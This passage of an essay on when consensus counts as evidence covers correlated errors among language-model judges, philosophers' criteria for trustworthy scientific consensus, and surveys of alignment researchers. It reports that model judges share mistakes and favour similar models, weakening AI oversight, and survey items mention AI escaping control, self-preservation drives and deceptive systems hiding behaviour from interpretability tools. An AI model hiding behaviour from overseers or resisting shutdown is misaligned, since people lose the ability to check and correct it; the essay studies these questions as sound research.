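Judgments can also become correlated through contact between the judges. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 students, in groups of twelve, to estimate geographical facts and crime statistics about Switzerland. The students answered each question five times and earned money for accuracy. Between rounds, some saw their group's average estimate, some saw every member's estimate, and some saw neither. Among students who saw others' answers, estimates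 drew closer together and confidence rose, but the groups did not become more accurate. An observer who saw only the final estimates would have thought the agreement was stronger evidence than it was. The same risk arises if schools discuss a paper publicly before anyone records their verdicts.

Evidence from working experts is mixed. In the professional forecasts described earlier, wider disagreement went with larger errors. But Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, examined expert judgements on questions whose answers later became known, and found that agreement among a panel's experts did not predict how well the panel performed.

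### Language models that err alike

Much of the recent evidence on shared mistakes comes from language models, because researchers can give hundreds of them the same questions and compare their errors. This evidence applies directly to alignment research that uses models as judges. Researchers can also use it to test whether judges from competing organisations make different errors.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models picked wrong answers at random. In a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, it happened 42% of the time, compared with about 13% at random. Some excess is unsurprising because some wrong answers are more tempting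 than others, but agreement is misleading when nearly everyone falls for the same wrong answer.

Models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, made more similar errors. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that more accurate models make more similar errors, using a different measure. That measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance given two models' accuracy, and accounts for how confident each model is in each option.

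Similarity also affects how models grade each other. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the free-text answers of 39 others without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after controlling for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked a smaller Qwen model as right 71% of the time and a Llama model as right 67% of the time. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model scored 51%. A judge that shares a misconception with the model it is grading marks the resulting mistake as correct.

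Several teams have since used the formula for effective numbers to measure whole panels. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence in each pair followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common label as correct. By the formula, the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72% of the time, barely better than the best single model. Nine independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%.

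All nine models agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Ambiguous items do not explain the shared errors, since the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges even where at least 80% of the human annotators agreed. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Choosing the best model from each family did not help either, as that panel of seven was equivalent to only 1.9 independent judges.

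Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two answers. One panel combined three leading models from competing companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt as judges to check labels for online shopping data. It found a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families.

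| Panel | Judges | Average correlation of errors | Worth in independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: seven model families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five small models, each with two prompts | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues: six leading models and five small ones | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| *SynthAVE*: combinations of model and prompt | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

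A panel whose members make more independent errors can still be less accurate. The mixed panel of eleven had the least correlated errors in the table, but its majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok. The small models made different mistakes largely because they made many more of them. Results also differ on whether a panel is better than its best member. Together, the 21 judges in *SynthAVE* outperformed every individual judge. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a reader who saw only the votes could not tell which one.

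Low average correlation can be misleading too, because an average over all pairs of judges can hide a bias that only some of them share. Hossain and colleagues took a panel's existing votes and reversed the official answers to some questions. They chose questions on which a group of judges with a shared bias already favoured the answer that would now be wrong. When they reversed 20% of the answers, the measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07, and the panel appeared to be worth 6.0 independent judges, up from 3.4. Yet verdicts that at least three-quarters of the judges supported were right only 79% of the time, down from 90% when the researchers had reversed 5%.

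Researchers from rival schools may differ more than models do. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators would count as between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges on similar tasks, about twice the estimate for the nine models. This comparison favours people, because human majorities also defined the right answers. Even so, it suggests that people working separately on a simple task provide only about half as much independent evidence as their number implies. Bowkis and colleagues expect automation to make the problem worse in alignment research, since AI research agents may share their weights, training data and training processes.

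### When unanimity is a warning sign

In the blind-spot model, a fourth endorsement can lower the probability that a paper is sound. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same effect in police identity parades. In their example, half of all suspects are guilty, and a witness normally picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. One parade in a hundred is biased, perhaps because only the suspect fits the description, and each witness then has a 90% chance of choosing the suspect, guilty or not. If three witnesses all choose the suspect, the probability of guilt is about 94%. A fourth matching identification lowers it to 92%, and thirteen lower it to about 52%, because so much agreement probably means the parade was biased.

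This reasoning makes sense of a rule in ancient Jewish law, under which the Sanhedrin, a court that tried most capital cases with 23 judges, acquitted a defendant if every judge found him guilty. Gunn and colleagues also apply their analysis to a computer test for prime numbers. Each run wrongly accepts a non-prime with probability at most 1/4, so k runs all do so with probability at most (1/4)ᵏ. If a hardware fault with probability p makes the program accept everything, the upper bound on the chance of error becomes p + (1 − p)(1/4)ᵏ. This is the blind-spot formula with different numbers, and repeating the test cannot bring the chance of error below p.

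Unanimity counts against a claim only if a shared error makes approval more likely than the truth does. Witnesses choose the suspect 90% of the time in a biased identity parade, but only 52% of the time in an honest one with a guilty suspect. Similarly, in the first version of the blind-spot model, papers with hidden flaws always pass, whereas each school rejects 30% of sound papers. A paper therefore has a 72% probability of being sound if exactly three of four schools endorse it, compared with 49% if all four do. The one rejection rules out the hidden flaw. If papers with hidden flaws merely look sound, schools reject them as often as sound papers, so a rejection no longer rules out the flaw. The probability is then 62% with three endorsements and 77% with four.

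*Consensus versus Unanimity*, by the philosopher Finnur Dellsén, makes a similar argument about large communities of experts. Suppose that 51 of 100 experts accept a theory, and a layperson thinks there is a 1% chance that nearly all the others will follow the majority. If they judge for themselves, each of the remaining 49 has a 90% chance of accepting the theory if it is true and a 10% chance if it is false. Even if the theory is true, all 49 would then accept it only about 0.6% of the time, so complete agreement should make the layperson much more suspicious of conformity. In this example, the theory is best supported when 95 experts accept it, and is only about as well supported when all 100 accept it as when 86 do.

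Dellsén concludes that the 97% consensus on human-caused climate change is plausibly better evidence for a layperson than complete agreement would be. The argument applies only where experts could reasonably be mistaken, so unanimity about the shape of the Earth isn't suspicious. It is also weaker for a handful of schools than for a hundred experts, because agreement among a few independent schools isn't unusual. Two independent schools that each endorse 70% of sound papers will jointly endorse about half of them.

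In his most general result, Dellsén treats false agreement as negligibly likely unless experts follow the crowd. But Knight and Leveson's programmers worked separately and their programs still failed on the same inputs, so the absence of conformity does not rule out shared error. Dissent is reassuring only if the dissenters would probably have approved a paper with the shared flaw. A school that rejects nearly everything will dissent whether or not the others have a blind spot, so its rejection is weak evidence that their agreement is sound.

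## When has scientific consensus been a sign of knowledge?

Nobody can count the flaws that every school of alignment research misses, but philosophers of science have looked for features of a scientific community that are easier to observe and that suggest its members agree because they know something. An outsider could look for these features without being able to judge the science.

### Ruling out other explanations

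In a 2003 article, the philosopher Aviezer Tucker compares agreement to the result of a controlled experiment. If the members of a test group have nothing in common except the drug they took, the drug probably explains any effect they share. Likewise, if people who agree share no interest, ideology or bias that would explain their agreement, the most likely explanation is that they know that what they agree on is true.

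Boaz Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013), sets out Tucker's three conditions for treating consensus as a sign of knowledge. The agreement must be uncoerced, the group must be large, and no subgroup may share an irrelevant property that explains its members' view. Soviet biologists' agreement on Trofim Lysenko's theory of adaptation fails the first condition because anyone who withheld support risked the Gulag. Miller suggests that the subgroups could be disciplines or schools of thought, so the test naturally suits agreement between schools. Members of one school may influence each other freely, provided that the schools reached their views separately and for no common irrelevant reason.

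The size condition is harder for alignment research to meet. Vridar's *How to recognize a trustworthy consensus* (2025), a blog post, quotes Tucker as holding that small groups can never be varied enough to exclude hidden biases. Suppose each school has its own bias, unrelated to the others, that leads it to endorse half of all unsound papers. Twenty such schools would unanimously endorse fewer than one in a million unsound papers. But five schools, roughly the number in alignment research, would unanimously endorse about 22 of the 700 unsound papers in the running example. If each still endorsed 70% of the 300 sound papers, all five would endorse about 50 of them. A unanimously endorsed paper would then have a 70% chance of being sound, which is useful but far from what Tucker had in mind.

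Tucker also counts an agreement as a consensus only if no expert dissents. Miller thinks this is too strict. A few scientists deny that HIV causes AIDS, but doctors treat patients on the basis that it does and universities teach it as fact, so it would be odd to say there is no consensus. Dellsén's argument about unanimity also counts against Tucker's requirement, since a little dissent can make a large agreement more credible.

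### Biases that happen to point the same way

The philosopher Miriam Solomon doubts that varied biases cancel out. In the 2001 book *Social Empiricism*, Solomon distinguishes influences on scientists' choice of theory that depend on the theory's successes, such as correct predictions or working technology, from those that do not, such as pride, ideology or a taste for simple theories. Solomon argues that influences of the second kind often happen to favor the same theory, so scientists with different motives settle on it while a rival with successes of its own gets too little attention.

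A theory can be right even if its supporters accepted it for poor reasons. Solomon argues that the consensus on plate tectonics in the mid-1960s need not have come from clear thinking and impartial methods, yet geologists still accept the theory. If Solomon is right about the causes, an outsider in 1965 should have believed the theory because of the geological evidence and given little extra weight to how many geologists accepted it.

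Tucker replied that such accidents are too unlikely to explain a consensus. As Miller reconstructs the dispute, let C be a consensus, K the hypothesis that the group has knowledge, and B₁ to Bₙ the biases of its n subgroups. Tucker takes Solomon to be claiming that:

P(C | B₁) × P(C | B₂) × … × P(C | Bₙ) > P(C | K)

The left side is the probability that every subgroup's bias leads it to the same view. It could exceed the right side only if each bias made agreement very likely and knowledge made it very unlikely, and Tucker finds both conditions implausible.

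Miller defends Solomon on both counts. People with many interests are almost bound to agree on something now and then. But knowledge does not guarantee agreement, because people who know the same thing may still misunderstand or dislike each other. Miller also points out that the left side gives the probability of complete agreement, which is tiny for any large group. Most real consensuses are large majorities rather than complete agreement. If each of 100 people has a 95% chance of believing something, all 100 will believe it only 0.6% of the time, but at least 90 will believe it about 99% of the time.

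With only a few schools, the inequality is easier to satisfy than Tucker assumed. In the running example, four independent schools unanimously endorse 24% of sound papers. If each school has its own reason to like a certain class of unsound papers, and so endorses 70% of them, the four will unanimously endorse 24% of those too. Unanimity is then no evidence for conclusions of that kind. This can happen without a shared blind spot, because a different motive misleads each school. Researchers might, for example, have different reasons to hope that the paper on the lie-detecting probe is right. An empirical researcher might want a quick test for new models, an interpretability researcher might want proof that a model's internal states are readable, and a researcher in scalable oversight might want something to help human judges.

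Miller's historical example is the cause of stomach ulcers. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors agreed that peptic ulcers came from excess acid and dismissed the theory that bacteria caused them. Miller finds several separate causes for their mistake. In 1954 Palmer, a prominent scientist, had published an apparent refutation of the bacterial theory, whose supporters had much lower status. Physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to survive. Drug companies had little reason to support a theory on which a single course of antibiotics would replace years of patented antacids. In 1984 Barry Marshall swallowed the bacteria, fell ill and cured himself with antibiotics. He and Robin Warren won the 2005 Nobel Prize in Medicine for their work on the bacterial theory.

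The example is less clear-cut than Miller needs. If most of the field deferred to Palmer, Tucker could say that its members shared a bias. Miller also acknowledges other explanations of the episode. Paul Thagard argues that the bacterial theory was not a coherent explanation until the mid-1980s. If so, doctors were responding reasonably to the evidence they had, and a wider mix of interests might not have helped. Kevin Zollman blames a combination of extreme views and rapid sharing of results. Miller, Thagard and Zollman all accept that a large, uncoerced profession was wrong for decades, but their explanations imply different remedies.

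Solomon's own remedy is for scientists to divide their efforts among theories in proportion to each theory's successes, so everyone should agree only when one theory has all of them. Naomi Oreskes, in *The Devil is in the (historical) details*, objects that arguably no theory in the history of science has met this standard, not even plate tectonics, which Solomon treats as the ideal case. Oreskes adds that Solomon overlooks how people have used dissent as a political tool, for example to cast doubt on the link between tobacco and cancer. Solomon's standard is a good reason not to expect all schools of alignment research to adopt one agenda. It is less relevant to their endorsement of a single paper, because a paper can be sound even if rival agendas have had successes too.

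### Miller's conditions

Miller keeps Tucker's idea that a consensus deserves trust when knowledge is the best explanation of it, but thinks Tucker's conditions don't rule out enough other explanations. People may agree on the truth by luck, like someone who reads the right time from a stopped watch. They may be unlucky, and agree on an error they have little chance of noticing because of misleading evidence or a shared prejudice. Or they may know that the evidence doesn't settle the matter, and agree in public for other reasons.

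Miller's example of agreement for reasons other than knowledge is *The Biological Effects of Atomic Radiation*, a 1956 report by the US National Academy of Sciences. Leading geneticists drafted it as a consensus statement, although they disagreed seriously about how much radiation was safe. The case comes from John Beatty's *Masking Disagreement among Experts* (2006), which examines how the panel weighed the advantages of consensus against those of reporting its disagreements accurately. According to Beatty, the geneticists hid their differences because they feared that physicists would otherwise claim authority over radiation safety, and because they believed that the public could not cope with scientific uncertainty.

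The signatures on the 1956 report showed only that the geneticists were willing to let it stand as the group's position, not that each had separately reached the published view. The same caution applies to joint statements on AI safety. Verdicts that each school gave in private, before anyone had a reason to appear united, would be better evidence of whether several schools think a paper is sound.

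Miller proposes three conditions for ruling out luck, stubborn error and public display as explanations for a consensus: shared standards, varied evidence and social diversity. The more fully a community meets these conditions, the more likely its consensus is to reflect knowledge.

For consensus to be a sign of knowledge, the parties must mean the same thing by what they agree on. Miller calls this social calibration and says it requires a common formalism (such as the equations of a theory), a common scheme of what the world contains, and common standards of evidence. Parties can sign a consensus document without it, as countries did at the 1994 United Nations conference on population in Cairo. According to the sociologist Saul Halfon, they standardised their demographic data but left key terms, including "family planning" and "reproductive rights", open to different readings. Each delegation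 could sign because it read the words in its own way. Halfon calls the result a functional consensus because it let people act as if they agreed. That may have been valuable for diplomacy, but it gave outsiders no reason to think that the delegations had all discovered the same truth.

Alignment researchers also use words that can make them seem to agree when they mean different things. An empirical researcher may call a model "deceptive" if it outputs statements that conflict with its internal states, while a theorist of agents may reserve the word for a system that misleads people to reach a goal. Both could agree that a probe detects deception.

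**Varied evidence.** Different kinds of evidence must all appear to support the agreed view. If the same pattern shows up under several types of microscope, for example, it is unlikely to be an artefact of any one of them. Miller thinks that varied evidence is what Tucker and Goldman were really looking for. Groups that work separately tend to use different methods, but they don't always, so Miller prefers to look at the evidence directly.

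The condition requires only that the evidence seems to agree, and that nobody is ignoring or suppressing evidence that seems to disagree. Miller thinks requiring real agreement would be too strict, because scientists can combine different kinds of evidence in several ways, each with drawbacks, and these can give different answers from the same studies.

In *Scientific Consensus and Expert Testimony in Courts*, Miller tests the account on a real dispute. In the 1980s and early 1990s, families sued the manufacturer of Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, claiming that it had caused birth defects. The American courts heard four kinds of evidence: comparisons of the drug's chemical structure with that of other substances, experiments on cells and tissue, animal studies, and epidemiological studies of mothers and babies. Most of the epidemiological studies from 1981 to 1994 found no effect,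 and a few were inconclusive. But of nine animal studies conducted between 1981 and 1988, four found harm, three found none and two were inconclusive. In 1985 a group of toxicologists wrote to the journal *Teratology* to say they were not convinced the drug was safe.

From the mid-1980s, judges increasingly prioritized epidemiology and refused to rely on animal studies or even admit them. With little demand for animal studies, researchers largely stopped doing them. Courts then cited a scientific consensus that the drug did not cause birth defects. Miller argues that this consensus failed two of the conditions because it rested on one kind of evidence and was shared by epidemiologists but not toxicologists.

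Miller does not say that Bendectin was harmful or that the courts decided wrongly. The epidemiological studies may have been enough on their own, but scientists' agreement gave the courts no additional reason to believe the drug was safe.

The legal scholar Joseph Sanders reads the same history more favourably, holding that the animal studies broadly supported the epidemiology. Animal tests give many false alarms, partly because researchers use large doses to compensate for small numbers of animals, and almost any substance is harmful at a large enough dose. So four harmful results out of nine are less alarming than they look. But Miller's argument about the process is stronger. Animal evidence stopped accumulating because courts lost interest in it, while toxicologists' doubts were still on record. If AI companies accepted only benchmark scores as evidence of safety, alignment researchers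 might stop producing anything else, and a later reader could mistake the absence of conflicting evidence for agreement among several kinds of evidence.

**Social diversity.** Miller argues for this condition with a thought experiment. Suppose scientists agree that passive smoking does not raise the risk of lung cancer. Epidemiologists find no correlation, and other researchers find that a chemical reaction in open air makes smoke less carcinogenic. The studies share no obvious questionable assumption. Then tobacco companies turn out to have funded all of them, directly or indirectly. The evidence is as varied as before, but the industry's influence now explains the agreement better than knowledge does. Miller concludes that a trustworthy consensus on passive smoking must include people with different financial ties, and both smokers and non-smokers.

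This is plausible given how much the results of company-funded and non-profit drug studies differed in the figures Goldman cites. Miller adds that diversity protects against influences nobody has thought of, much as random assignment in a clinical trial balances out unknown differences between patients. The anthropologist Emily Martin argued that biologists long overlooked the egg's active part in fertilisation because they pictured it as a sleeping beauty waiting for the sperm. Those biologists would probably not have included this picture in a list of their likely biases.

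The philosopher Jacob Stegenga disputes whether diversity is necessary. According to Miller's *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, Stegenga thinks a community can earn trust by considering all the available evidence, judging it on several criteria, and using methods strict enough to limit personal interpretation. Diversity often helps with the first two but can hinder the third, since people with very different outlooks may find it harder to agree on strict methods. Stegenga's alternative is of little use to alignment research, which has no strict method for deciding what results on a proxy show.

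### Surviving criticism

The philosopher Helen Longino puts more weight on how members of a community criticize each other's ideas. Scientists need background assumptions to get from data to theory, and they rarely notice the ones that everyone around them shares. Longino therefore wants any consensus to come from critical dialogue in which, as Miller quotes her, "all relevant perspectives are represented". On this account, a paper gains credibility when people who don't share its assumptions criticize it and its authors have good answers. An interpretability paper that no theorist of agents has read has not passed this test, even if nobody disputes it.

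Miller's survey lists four norms that Longino thinks a community must follow for its agreement to count as knowledge. The community must have public places for criticism, and its members must change their views in response to criticism where appropriate. They must also share public standards for evaluating theories and give people a say based only on their ability and expertise.

Goldman objects that the norms are either so loose that creationists could meet them by reviewing each other's papers in their own journal, or so strict that evolutionary biologists would break them by not debating creationists. Solomon and Richardson add that scientists have gained knowledge without following the norms, and that allowing criticism does not ensure that anyone will criticise. For instance, schools of alignment research could all post on the same forum and still ignore each other's work.

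Evidence on whether discussion improves group judgement is mixed. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas cites psychological studies in which critical discussion led people towards the truth, while Solomon and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein cite others in which it made groups more extreme. Solomon and Sunstein would rather combine judgements that people formed separately. The study of Swiss students whose estimates converged without improving is weak evidence against discussion, because the students saw only each other's numbers. Longino expects discussion to help by letting people give reasons and find mistakes, and the students could do neither.

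### Measuring consensus from citations

Someone has to read the literature and judge it to apply Miller's conditions. The sociologists Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman tried to do without that judgement in *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation* (2010). They started from Bruno Latour's idea that a scientific fact is a "black box" that researchers use without looking inside. If so, the papers on a settled question should no longer fall into camps that cite mostly their own members.

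To measure this, Shwed and Bearman collected the papers on a question, drew the network of citations between them and used an algorithm to divide it into closely connected groups. They then calculated the network's modularity, which is the share of citations that stay inside the groups minus the share that would do so by chance. If two schools publish and cite equally often, half of all citations would stay within a school by chance. The modularity is then 0.4 if 90% of citations stay within a school, and 0 if only half do. Shwed and Bearman infer consensus when modularity falls to a low level and stays there, as adams and Light (2015) explain in *Scientific consensus, the law, and same sex parenting outcomes*. adams and Light applied the method to research about the children of same-sex couples and found a consensus, dating from early in the twenty-first century, that these children fare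 no differently from others.

Shwed and Bearman first tried the method on six questions that scientists now regard as settled, including whether smoking causes cancer and whether coffee does. The importance of divisions in the network declined as consensus formed. They also looked at two questions that were still being debated in public, whether mobile phones cause cancer and whether vaccines cause autism. *Symmetry Is Beautiful* (2012) describes three patterns. Climate research followed a spiral, in which answers quickly led to new questions. Research on smoking in the 1950s followed a cycle, in which scientists kept returning to old questions. Research on autism and vaccines was flat, because scientists were responding to outside critics whose objections had no bearing on the science.

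According to a project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, the literature on smoking and cancer unexpectedly looked strongly divided again in the 1970s. Interviews with the scientists responsible showed that the division came from their work on a safer cigarette. People can work on safer cigarettes without doubting that ordinary ones cause cancer, so a split in the citations may reflect either a new line of work or a disagreement.

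Another objection to the method, made by Bruggeman, Traag and Uitermark in *Detecting Communities through Network Data* (2012), is that it treats every citation as a sign of agreement, although scientists sometimes cite a paper to attack it. Shwed and Bearman replied that their critics had misunderstood what the groups in the network were for, and that sorting friendly citations from hostile ones would take expert judgement, which the method was designed to avoid. Open disagreement does seem to be rare. *Investigating disagreement in the scientific literature* found it in only about 0.31% of the sentences in which scientists cite other work. But the other sentences do not all express agreement, since scientists cite many papers only as background.

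The method would be hard to apply to alignment research. Pessimists often cite other schools' work to explain why it will fail, and each such citation would make the field look more united. Much of the argument also takes place in forum posts, which ordinary citation databases do not cover. Even a clear result would show only whether researchers had stopped arguing, which, as adams and Light point out, is different from being correct. The ulcer researchers had largely stopped arguing even though they were wrong.

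### How much must rivals share?

Miller wants the parties to a consensus to share standards and also to be diverse, but these demands can conflict. Schools that differ deeply may mean different things when they endorse a paper. If they have a lot in common, they may endorse it for the same mistaken reason.

The sociologist Steve Fuller thinks that a genuine consensus requires scientists to share an interpretation of their theory as well as standards. Miller explains that Fuller distinguishes an essential consensus, in which a group decides on the same thing by the same standards, from an accidental one, in which individuals arrive at the same words for their own reasons. His typical example of an accidental consensus is an opinion poll. Nobody checks that the respondents understood the question in the same way, and a pollster could change the result by rewording it. Fuller suspects that scientists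 who share only a formalism and rules of evidence are in a similar position and that their differences will emerge later.

Miller responds with the example of quantum mechanics. Physicists disagree about what the theory implies about reality. On one interpretation, every possible outcome of a measurement happens in some branch of the world, and others deny this. But they all use the same mathematics and derive the same predictions from it, so Miller thinks they have a real consensus on the theory's empirical content. Disagreement about standards of proof, however, can prevent such a consensus in Miller's view. Mathematical intuitionists, for example, reject proofs that something exists unless the proof shows how to construct it. If some mathematicians accept a theorem because of a non-constructive proof and the intuitionists refuse, the community as a whole has no consensus that counts as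 knowledge.

Fuller's second argument is that if scientists interpret a theory differently, their combined reasons for it will probably contradict each other, even if each scientist's own reasons are consistent. It is then hard to see how the group could know something on those grounds. Miller replies that consensus means accepting a claim for the purposes of research, which does not require everyone to believe it. The members' reasons need only be consistent with a shared aim, such as making accurate predictions.

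That reply helps less with alignment papers. A reader who asks whether a paper is sound wants to know what the reviewers believe, and the geneticists of 1956 accepted a common position too. A better answer to Fuller is that contradictory reasons can support the same conclusion. Suppose two schools hold rival theories of how language models work, and each correctly shows that its own theory implies that the probe will catch deception in ordinary use. The theories cannot both be true, and a reader gives each a 40% chance of being true, which leaves a 20% chance that both are false. One school's argument alone then makes the conclusion at least 40% likely, and the two together make it at least 80% likely, even though at least one school is wrong about the reasons. This support would be weaker if the theories shared a doubtful assumption, because the chance that both are false would then be much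 larger than 20%.

The table illustrates the conflict between sharing standards and being diverse. It shows how much a second school's endorsement adds, depending on how that school relates to the first. In the running example, half of the papers that the first school endorses are sound. We assume that a school that misunderstands the papers endorses half of the sound ones and half of the unsound ones.

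| The second school | Sound papers it endorses | Unsound papers it endorses | Chance that a paper both endorse is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the first school half the time | 85% | 65% | 57% |
| Judges the same claim independently | 70% | 30% | 70% |
| Judges a different claim half the time | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| Always judges a different claim | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A second school's agreement is most useful when that school understands the paper exactly as the first does but has its own evidence, theories and interests. This is possible in principle because people can share a language and rules of evidence without sharing much else. Miller notes that the parties do not even have to use the same formalism, as long as they accept each other's. A theorist of agents does not have to run experiments, but must be willing to treat a well-run experiment as evidence.

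Alignment schools meet this requirement for some claims better than for others. Almost everyone in the field would accept that leaked test data ruins an experiment, or that a proof with a gap is not a proof. But they disagree about whether results from today's models are evidence about far more capable ones. This is a disagreement over standards, much like the intuitionists' disagreement with other mathematicians. Following Miller's advice on quantum mechanics, a reader would count the schools as agreeing only on what they all accept. For the lie-detecting probe, they would all accept that it caught 95% of the lies a particular model told on command. Their agreement on this would be genuine, but another team could also check the figure by repeating the experiment. Agreement between schools would then be most trustworthy for claims like this one, which readers can assess without relying on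 it.

Miller's condition may be too strict here. If a mathematician finds a proof that does construct the object in question, intuitionists and their opponents can both accept it because it meets the stricter standard, even though they still disagree about what a proof has to do. An alignment paper could also satisfy both sides. Suppose a new experiment tested the probe on models that lied in pursuit of goals they had acquired in training, and the theorist who had rejected the first version of the paper now agreed that its conclusion followed. The two reviewers would still have different standards, but they would be judging the same claim, and the paper would have met both standards. Such an endorsement is informative only if the theorist's standard is related to whether the paper is sound and both reviewers say exactly which conclusion they are endorsing.

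Social diversity is a separate matter, and the names of the schools are a poor guide to it. Two researchers who disagree about method may still be paid by the same AI company or owe their careers to the same funder.

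## How independent are the schools of alignment research?

Researchers who constantly disagree can still make the same mistakes. To measure the schools' independence directly, someone would have to ask members of each school to judge the same papers, wait until it was clear which papers were sound, and count how often the schools were wrong about the same ones. The surveys below cover forecasts, priorities and general beliefs, so they show how much researchers disagree but not whether they make the same mistakes.

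### What the surveys found

In spring 2024, about 125 alignment researchers answered a questionnaire from AE Studio, a company with its own alignment agenda. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports that respondents were most excited about interpretability and about evaluations, meaning tests of what models can and will do. They were less excited about plans to have AI systems solve alignment, and least excited about theory. They generally doubted that existing agendas covered the plausible approaches well. AE Studio had a reason to welcome that answer because it pursues neglected approaches, but people who suspect that their field has blind spots would also be expected to give it.

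Respondents predicted their colleagues' favourite research directions accurately but misjudged other views. Most did not expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, within five years. They wrongly thought their colleagues did. If researchers defer to what they take to be the majority view, they could publicly agree on something few of them believe.

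The respondents also had a lot in common. Berg and colleagues recruited nearly all of them through LessWrong. Most were under 30, men outnumbered women by about nine to one, and only four called themselves conservative. The sample does poorly by Miller's standard of social diversity, but recruiting on one forum may make the field look more uniform than it is.

For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and found more opposition to standard views than expected. Seven accepted, to some degree, the scenario in which a misaligned AI takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. Interviewees often complained that the AI safety community was too insular and did too little independent thinking. Many criticised the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares and Yudkowsky work, but nobody from MIRI was available for an interview.

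The sharpest division appears in a survey that reached well beyond alignment research. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports answers from 111 AI experts, after 1,090 people were emailed. Their beliefs fell into two clusters. People in the first saw AI as a controllable tool with no goals of its own and thought warnings of catastrophe were overstated. People in the second saw future AI as an agent that may escape control and develop a drive to preserve itself. The table gives average answers on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

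| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Advanced AIs will develop self-preservation drives | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

These differences mostly separate alignment researchers from other AI experts, not one alignment school from another. Only 9.3% of the respondents were safety researchers, and most of those had taken part in the same Cambridge fellowship. Their average scores are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered these questions. If so, at least five of the seven strongly disagreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving system. If a paper depends on this point, a sceptical academic would be a more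 independent reviewer than a second alignment researcher.

Field suspects that much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with alignment research. 63% of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence", or had only heard of it. This is the idea that systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as survival. Respondents who knew the term better were slightly less likely to call the risks overstated (the correlation was −0.23). But the causation could run the other way, since people who find the risks implausible have little reason to read about them. Respondents also read a short article, usually one warning about the dangers of technology, and it barely changed their views. That fits a little better with scepticism causing the unfamiliarity, although a few minutes' reading is a weak test.

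A 2026 survey called *What is the Alignment Community Thinking?* comes closer to measuring disagreement within the field. CaML, a group that wants AI systems to show compassion for all sentient beings, had 14 researchers privately rate 14 statements from −5 (strongly disagree) to +5 (strongly agree). Users of the Effective Altruism Forum then rated the same statements and one more, casting 1,444 votes. Among the forum users, 84% agreed that deceptive AI systems will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools. The researchers were divided, with an average rating of +0.4 and a standard deviation of 2.6. Ratings spread evenly across all eleven points would have a standard deviation of 3.2, so the researchers were close to having no common view. This disagreement matters for papers like the one on the lie-detecting probe, because a reviewer's opinion of interpretability tools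 will affect how they interpret the probe's results.

However, the panel was a poor sample of the field. A commenter, Howie Lempel, counted about five members who worked mainly on animal welfare or digital sentience and at least two more who focused on suffering. He doubted anyone would say that such people make up close to half of core alignment researchers. CaML accepted this, but replied that it helped to include people who had thought deeply about these subjects. CaML also found that respondents had read words such as "suffering" and "neglected" differently, so some of the apparent disagreement was only about what the words meant.

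A survey of AI safety leaders in February 2026, before an invitation-only summit on existential risk, drew a similar complaint. The 59 attendees who let their answers be published gave estimates from 5% to 95% for the chance that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100. One critic said that the organisers had drawn mainly on the circles around two shared offices, Constellation in Berkeley and Trajan House in Oxford, and that these circles represented perhaps 30% of thinking on the subject. Another listed five other clusters, including MIRI, academic machine learning and campaigners for a pause, and asked whether the organisers had invited each cluster's strongest critics of the consensus. One attendee thought that about half of the five were decently represented. An organiser replied that the selection was fair for an event about existential risk and that the answers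 still showed a wide range of views. The critics and the organiser could both be right, because people who share concepts and sources can still estimate a risk very differently.

### What the Singapore Consensus agreed on

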